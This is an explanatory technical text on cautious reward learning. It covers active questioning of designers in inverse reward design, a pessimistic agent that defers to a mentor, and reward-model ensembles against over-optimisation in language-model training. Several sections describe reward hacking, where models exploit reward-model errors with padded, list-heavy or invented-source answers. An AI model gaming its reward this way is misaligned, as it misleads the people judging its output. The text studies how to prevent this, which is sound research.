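The delivery robot's shortcut has an expected score of 7, and its detour always scores 4. If the designer could say for certain whether the unfamiliar strip is dangerous, the robot would take the shortcut if the strip was safe and the detour if not, for an expected score of 9.4. The answer raises the expected score by 2.4 points for a robot that plans for the average reward, and by 5.4 for a maximin robot, which would otherwise take the detour.

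Now suppose the designer gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. If the designer says the strip is safe, the probability of reward B falls from 10% to about 0.6%, but not to zero. A maximin robot that considers every reward with nonzero probability would still take the detour. A robot that draws ten rewards from its posterior does better, because the chance that B is among them falls from 65% to 6%. A cautious robot therefore needs some way to disregard improbable rewards if answers from a fallible designer are to change what it does.

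### Choosing the question

In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues have the robot offer the designer a short list of reward functions. The designer picks the one that produces the best behaviour on a training map, and the robot updates its posterior as in inverse reward design. The normalising constant is now easy to compute because it sums over only the rewards on the list.

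A short list of reward functions can also reveal preferences that the best behaviour doesn't show. In one example, Alice wants a $7 nonstop daytime flight, which doesn't show how she feels about flying overnight. The program therefore offers her two reward functions that lead to worse choices, a $6 overnight flight and an $8 daytime one. She picks the reward function that leads to the $8 flight, so the program learns that she cares more about avoiding an overnight flight than about saving $2.

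The robot chooses the list with the highest expected information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. The first term is high when the robot can't guess the answer. The second term, which is subtracted, is the unpredictability that would remain even if the robot knew the true reward. For example, if both rewards on a list produce the same path, the designer is equally likely to pick either one, so each term is one bit and the gain is zero.

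For the same reason, no question about a lava-free map can reveal the weight on lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest designing environments that contain the missing features.

Information gain also does not measure whether the answer would change the robot's behaviour, whereas Regan and Boutilier chose questions by their effect on regret. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly directs questions to situations where the learned policy could go badly wrong. In a gridworld, a driving simulator and a table-setting task, its method did better than standard ways of choosing questions.

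### Asking about batches of new maps

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (RBAIRD), a 2023 project by Panagiotis Liampas, extends the method to maps that the agent encounters in use. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts cautiously under its current posterior and stores the maps it encounters until it has a batch.
2. It chooses a list of five reward functions with high expected information gain over the whole batch.
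3. For each map in the batch, the designer picks the reward on the list that works best there.
4. The agent updates its posterior on these answers one map at a time, so the result from each map becomes the prior for the next.
5. After a set number of such questions, the agent replans and carries its posterior over to the next batch.

Liampas also tried asking the designer for one answer covering a whole batch of maps, but the posterior did not converge on a single reward. A reward that works best on one map can do badly on another, so the choice for the whole batch is ambiguous.

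The experiments used 12-by-12 grids and a simulated designer. With the earlier method, which asks about a single map, the agent came close to optimal after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. RBAIRD identified it exactly in all three of these set-ups:

| Set-up | Questions needed | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 batches of 5 maps, 5 questions per batch | 6 | 30 |
| 11 batches of 5 maps, 1 question per batch | 3 | 15 |
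| 4 batches of 10 maps, 3 questions per batch | 1 | 10 |

Counting answers measures the designer's work more fairly than counting questions, because each question requires a separate answer for every map in the batch. RBAIRD needed between a fifth and three-fifths as many answers as the earlier method. Asking about more varied maps helped more than asking repeatedly about the same ones.

In another test, each of six batches introduced features that earlier maps had lacked, and the agent asked two questions per batch. It reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, only slightly more than when every feature was present from the start. But it had received those 40 answers by the end of the fourth batch, before the last two groups of features appeared. The agent may have managed this because it chooses from a fixed list of candidate rewards. If only one candidate fits the answers about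 familiar features, the agent also adopts that candidate's weights for features it has never seen. Knowing how a real designer values grass reveals little about how they value lava, so the test may overstate how quickly an agent can learn about new features.

### The cost of caution between questions

While it waits for answers, the RBAIRD agent plans with either the lowest sampled reward for each square, as in Lavaland, or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance. A multiple of 1 gave the best balance of reward and certainty, but that setting depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling all of them doubles the average and quadruples the variance.

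Liampas measured true reward as well as uncertainty, and found that while the agent was unsure of the reward, the cautious planner earned much less than one that used the average reward. The difference disappeared abruptly at about the point where the average-reward planner became optimal. The cautious planner's score was less uncertain, however. When the agent was most unsure in the new-feature test, the variance across rewards sampled from its own posterior was almost half that of the average-reward planner. The study did not count disasters avoided, so it supports asking the designer questions more strongly than it supports being cautious in the meantime.

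Liampas also warns that a heavy penalty on variance could make an agent choose an action known to be harmful over a good one with an uncertain reward.

### Handing control to a mentor

The pessimistic agent that michaelcohen designed with Marcus Hutter asks its mentor to choose an action rather than give an opinion. It defers when the mentor looks likely to do better, and also whenever its own worst case is zero, the lowest possible reward.

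Their main safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the robot entering lava. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of the posterior that the agent's set of world models must cover. The denominator is the prior probability of the model $\mu_E$, which matches the real world exactly until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on.

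Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ makes the same predictions as the true model, so observations support both equally. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ stays in the agent's set, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another action or defers to the mentor. Nobody has to describe $E$ in advance or even know that it is bad. But the theorem also applies to good events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid causing a good event until the mentor has done so.

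The required pessimism can be extreme. If $\mu_E$ has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor choose the actions for a period beforehand would help by raising the probability of the true model, and of $\mu_E$ with it.

The agent's models must include the true world and be complex enough to compute whether $E$ has happened. The theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing $E$, after which the agent may cause it too. The guarantee therefore protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted to avoid it.

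The performance results also assume that the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and michaelcohen proves that the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. But these results give no upper bound on how long the agent takes to learn.

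They also don't limit the total number of requests. The chance of deferring falls to zero, but if it were $1/t$ at step $t$, the expected number of requests would still grow without bound. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that when their agent can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar states, both its regret and its number of requests grow more slowly than the length of the task, even when some mistakes are irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) explains that help matters here because most algorithms that learn as they go try every kind of behaviour to see what works, which is acceptable only if no mistake is irreparable.

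Computation is the main obstacle to using the pessimistic agent. The published algorithm checks every possible future up to a fixed horizon, which is 44 steps for a discount factor of 0.9 and an error tolerance of 0.01. Even with two actions, two observations and two possible rewards at each step, that gives about $5 \times 10^{39}$ futures, which the agent must evaluate under every model in its set. michaelcohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple world model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. This approximation might lose the safety guarantee.

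### Tests with people in 2026

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the problem of missing features by having the robot design the environments used in its questions. The robot samples different plausible rewards, finds the best path under each, and changes the environment so that comparing two paths is as informative as possible. The environments are simulated, so the robot can ask about a dangerous route without driving it.

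Twenty-five people answered six questions per task. In a delivery task, the learned reward had a median correlation of 0.78 with the intended one, compared with 0.57 for a method that used random paths in random environments. In a tabletop task, the figures were 0.97 and 0.75, but that difference was not statistically significant. Participants also found the questions easier to answer.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot learns from demonstrations in which a person taught some features well and neglected others. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features and discards its conclusions about the others, so its questions concentrate on the neglected features. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

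They tested this with 12 people and a simulated robot arm carrying coffee. After ten questions per task, the targeted questions and the explanations had each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it most. But some participants didn't like concentrating on one feature, and one was unsure how much to prioritise it over the others. In simulations where only one feature was in doubt, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse because the answers contained nothing about trade-offs. Similarly, an answer about lava alone could show that lava is bad without showing how long a detour is worth taking to avoid it.

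In both studies, the researchers told participants what the robot should do, so they tested whether people can communicate known goals, not whether people know what they want. In their user study, Merker and colleagues also gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. Neither study included a hazard that the robot's features didn't capture or tested how the robot should act while waiting for an answer.

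### What asking cannot fix

The simulated designer in *Active Inverse Reward Design* made random errors at exactly the rate the robot assumed. Asking more questions can make up for random errors, and noisy answers raised the number of questions needed in the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026). Extra questions help much less when the designer has a consistent misunderstanding, such as always mixing up two switches.

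Questions can also make a robot confidently wrong if the true reward isn't among its candidates. Mindermann and colleagues tested this by having the robot assume that the reward was a weighted sum of features when the true reward also depended on combinations of them. After the questions, the robot still had high regret on new maps but little uncertainty left, so a cautious planner would have had little reason to be careful.

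A robot sometimes has no time to ask the designer a question. A robot moving at 4.5 metres per second, about the speed of the off-road vehicle on the snowy course, travels 45 metres during a ten-second wait for a reply. The robot can stop and wait only if stopping is safe. RBAIRD queries the designer about maps after the agent encounters them, so only its planner protects the agent during the first encounter.

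A robot also has to notice that something is new. If the Lavaland classifier labels a lava square as the target, the square may score well under every plausible reward, so the robot has nothing to ask about. Merker and colleagues use a language model to classify which features are irrelevant to the task, and the robot assumes those features have weights close to zero. If the model wrongly classified a hazard as irrelevant, the robot would be unlikely to ask about it.

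## Taking the lowest score from several reward models in language-model training

Developers of language models also ask people questions, but they usually collect the answers before training. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices, typically through

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

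If the reward model scores answer A 1 point above answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The model's scores are then used in place of human judgements. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the same model before this stage. A simpler method, best-of-n, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates. With more optimisation, scores keep rising, but quality improves only at first and then often declines. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward lost this way can grow exponentially as the reward model's errors get larger or the penalty gets weaker.

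The worst-case approach is to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores. An error that inflates only one model's score for an answer then does not raise the answer's final score.

### Five small reward models and a gold model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this on small language models. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained five much smaller reward models on its labels. All five used the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score.

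Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$:

$$\text{mean: } \bar{R} \qquad \text{lowest: } \min_i R_i \qquad \text{variance-penalised: } \bar{R} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - \bar{R}\right)^2$$

In the best-of-n tests, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model. The researchers then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people, and the gain rose to as much as 75%. With these noisy labels, the mean eventually over-optimised, but the lowest-score and variance-penalised rules did not.

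Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules alone reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for leaving the reference policy prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

With clean labels, much of the benefit may have come from using several models rather than from taking the lowest score, because averaging their scores also helped. The noisy labels were a fairly easy test, because flipping labels at random doesn't favour any particular kind of answer, whereas real people might share a preference for long or confident ones.

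Running five reward models takes a lot of computation. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave a single network three scoring layers and used the lowest of the three scores. This did about as well as three separate models in a similar test.

### When the models disagree and when they are wrong together

Suppose three reward models score four answers to the same question. The variance penalty uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

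| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |
| Off-topic | 1 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Unusual but excellent | 9 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Padded and evasive | 2 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 |

Model 1 scores the off-topic answer so far above its true value that the answer's mean score is higher than the plain answer's. The other two rules avoid this error because the models disagree about the off-topic answer. But all three models overrate the padded answer by at least 6 points, so it ranks first under every rule. Its scores are as close together as the plain answer's, so their spread doesn't reveal the error.

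The unusual answer shows a drawback of caution. It is the best of the four, but model 2 scores it too low, and both cautious rules rank it below the plain answer. The Lavaland robot would avoid a pot of gold in much the same way.

### Scores without a common zero

Like maximin planning, the lowest-score rule requires the models' scores to share a zero point. Training on comparisons doesn't provide one, because only differences between scores affect the predicted choices. If Model 2 scored every answer to this question 10 points higher, it would fit the human data equally well, but the unusual answer's lowest score would become 9 and the plain answer's 6, reversing their order.

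Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that this makes the minimum meaningless unless the designer corrects for it. They add a small term to the training objective that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero. In effect, each model then scores answers relative to the typical training answer to the same prompt.

### Errors that survive a varied ensemble

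To make their reward models more varied, Eisenstein and colleagues also trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but when two from different original training runs each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time. Ensembles that combined models from different original training runs did better than ensembles that, like Coste and colleagues', varied only the fine-tuning seeds.

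Even so, the varied ensembles shared some errors:

- After training for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human preference data.
- After training for summary quality, summaries were twice as long and copied longer passages from the source.
- After training for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

These ensembles averaged their members' scores. Taking the lowest score instead might have helped with lists, because only three of the five members produced such a large increase when used alone. It would have helped less with the summaries, where all the members rewarded the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training can push a language model towards answers so unlike the human data that every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

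Recent theory supports this account. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are unbiased, training on the ensemble approaches the result of training on the true reward as the ensemble grows, but reward hacking persists if the models share an error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much error averaging leaves. If each of $J$ models has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the variance of the mean's error is

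$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models still leaves 60% of a single model's error variance, and averaging an unlimited number would leave half. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' scores alone aren't enough to identify the error they share. Three models that all overrate a padded answer by 7 points give the same scores as three unbiased models judging an answer that really is 7 points better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a checked solution to a maths problem, or further assumptions.

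### Does the lowest score still do best?

Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum worked worse overall than the other rules for combining scores. The table shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the original language model in best-of-n tests, using ensembles of reward models from different original training runs. A larger reward model judged the answers.

| Task | Reward-model size | Single model | Mean | Lowest |
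|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue | 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue | 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Dialogue | 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The mean won five of the six comparisons, and both rules always beat a single model. The judge was trained on the same human data as the ensembles, so it may have overrated some of the same answers. The results may differ from Coste and colleagues' partly because these tests used at most 64 answers instead of 12,500, which left fewer chances to exploit an error in one model.

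Afrin and Shihab's more recent test also found no clear winner. Five reward models were used to choose among 32 attempts by a small language model at each of 120 maths problems. The lowest-score rule picked a correct solution to 13 problems, the mean 12, and the best single model 9. The test was too small to distinguish the other rules from the mean. At least one attempt was correct for 44 of the problems, so every rule missed most of the problems it could have solved.

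The case for using several varied reward models is stronger than the case for taking their lowest score. Taking the lowest score seems most useful when the labels are noisy and the model is strongly optimized against the reward.

### One formula for optimism and pessimism

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that the rules Coste and colleagues compared are special or approximate cases of one formula:

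$$R_{\text{cautious}} = -\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-R_i/\tau}\right)$$

As in the worst-case game, an opponent shifts probability towards the models that give low scores, but it now pays a cost for doing so, and $\tau$ sets the price. A very high price leaves the mean, and a price near zero gives the minimum. With the four answers from before, the formula gives:

| Answer | Mean | τ = 10 | τ = 2 | Lowest |
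|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 6 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Off-topic | 7 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Unusual but excellent | 8 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Padded and evasive | 9 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8 |

Setting $\tau = 2$ puts the first three answers in the right order, which neither the mean nor the minimum does. The padded answer still ranks first at every setting.

Removing both minus signs gives an optimistic rule, under which disagreement raises an answer's score. At $\tau = 2$ the off-topic answer would get 9.9. This rule comes from a Bayesian calculation that treats $e^{r/\tau}$ as the probability that an answer with reward $r$ is optimal, then averages over the uncertainty about $r$, so a Bayesian system is not necessarily cautious.

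The variance-penalised rule matches the cautious formula exactly when the scores follow a normal distribution and $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$. Otherwise it can be too harsh. In the earlier table, it gave the off-topic answer 0.7, although no model had scored that answer below 4. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule for small ensembles, which contain too few scores to estimate the rest of the distribution. They also suggest setting $\tau$ equal to the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so that designers wouldn't have to tune it. But they acknowledge that the two settings serve different purposes and need not match. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which setting works best.

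### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. This too can over-optimise. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a pessimistic version called PEPO:

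1. Split the human comparisons into separate parts.
2. Train a lightly modified copy of the language model on each part.
3. Weight each possible answer by the lowest probability that any copy gives it, after a correction that puts the copies on a common scale for each prompt.

To sample from the result, the system draws an answer from one copy and sometimes rejects it. If that copy gives the answer a corrected probability of 30% and the lowest probability from any copy is 3%, the system keeps the answer one time in ten. When the copies' distributions overlap little, this can take many attempts. Barla and colleagues suggest that the model could then answer "I don't know".

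With a finite number of prompts and answers, PEPO provably comes close to any policy whose answers the data cover well. The data need not cover every possible answer, and the designer need not know how likely each recorded answer was to appear. The bound for ordinary DPO depends on coverage of all policies, including ones nobody would want.

In tests, DPO's answers improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while PEPO's improved and then levelled off. At their best, PEPO's answers beat the original model's 76.1% of the time with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model. The better of two other pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Using more copies than necessary lowered the results for two of the models, because each copy learned from less data.

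The proof covers minimums over whole answers, but these large tests used a faster approximation that works one token, or word fragment, at a time. The main comparisons also don't test averaging the copies instead, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from taking the minimum.

### Staying close to what the reward model has seen

Another approach is to stop the language model from producing text that the reward model can't score reliably. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token in its training data. When the language model chooses a token that the predictions indicate is unsupported by that data, the paper's method, BSPO, gives that choice the lowest possible value. It leaves the values of supported choices unchanged.

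In their experiments, a small reward model agreed with a larger gold model on 75.9% of comparisons involving supported answers, but on only 58.1% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50% agreement. With reward models of three sizes, BSPO's gold score kept rising during training. Policies trained on ensembles of four reward models, using either the minimum score or a variance penalty, still over-optimised.

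Dai and colleagues prove that BSPO converges to the best policy, as measured by the reward model, among those that use only supported tokens. The method therefore can't correct errors that the reward model learned from its training data. If people in that data preferred padded answers, padding would count as supported. BSPO also treats all unsupported text as bad, much as Syed and Schapire's apprentice treats rarely seen actions as leading to a dead state.

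*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the influence of a reward when several value estimates disagree or when human annotators disagree. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds. Singha also tested it on simulated robots, but not on language models, and the annotators were simulated too. Singha proves that learning settles on a single solution, but not that the solution is good. The method assumes that the expected error in a reward stays below some limit that rises with disagreement. This assumption can fail, as it does for the padded answer, whose scores are far too high but close together.

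### Disagreement between models and uncertainty about people

Taking an ensemble's lowest score differs from maximin planning over a posterior because the minimum is taken separately for each answer. Suppose a language model can be bold or careful on two equally common prompts. One reward model gives the bold answer 10 points on the first prompt and 2 on the second, and another gives it 2 and 10. Both give every careful answer 5. Bold answers average 6 points under either model, so a maximin planner that compares whole policies would choose them. Taking the minimum for each answer gives every bold answer 2 points, so training would favour careful ones. The per-step rule in Lavaland has the same effect.

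The spread between reward models also may not match the uncertainty about what people want. Suppose nobody compared answers that cite invented sources. A posterior could then keep both the possibility that people mind invented sources a lot and the possibility that they mind only a little, provided the prior included both. But five networks trained on the same comparisons might all have learned that people like detailed, confident answers, and so all give high scores to answers with invented sources. The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* doesn't need a trained network for each plausible reward, because it defines its reward set by a given correlation with the proxy on a reference policy's behaviour.

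An ensemble can also hide disagreement between people. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, each reward model can fit the data by scoring short answers about 0.4 points higher. The models would then agree almost perfectly, even though the people who supplied the comparisons disagree.
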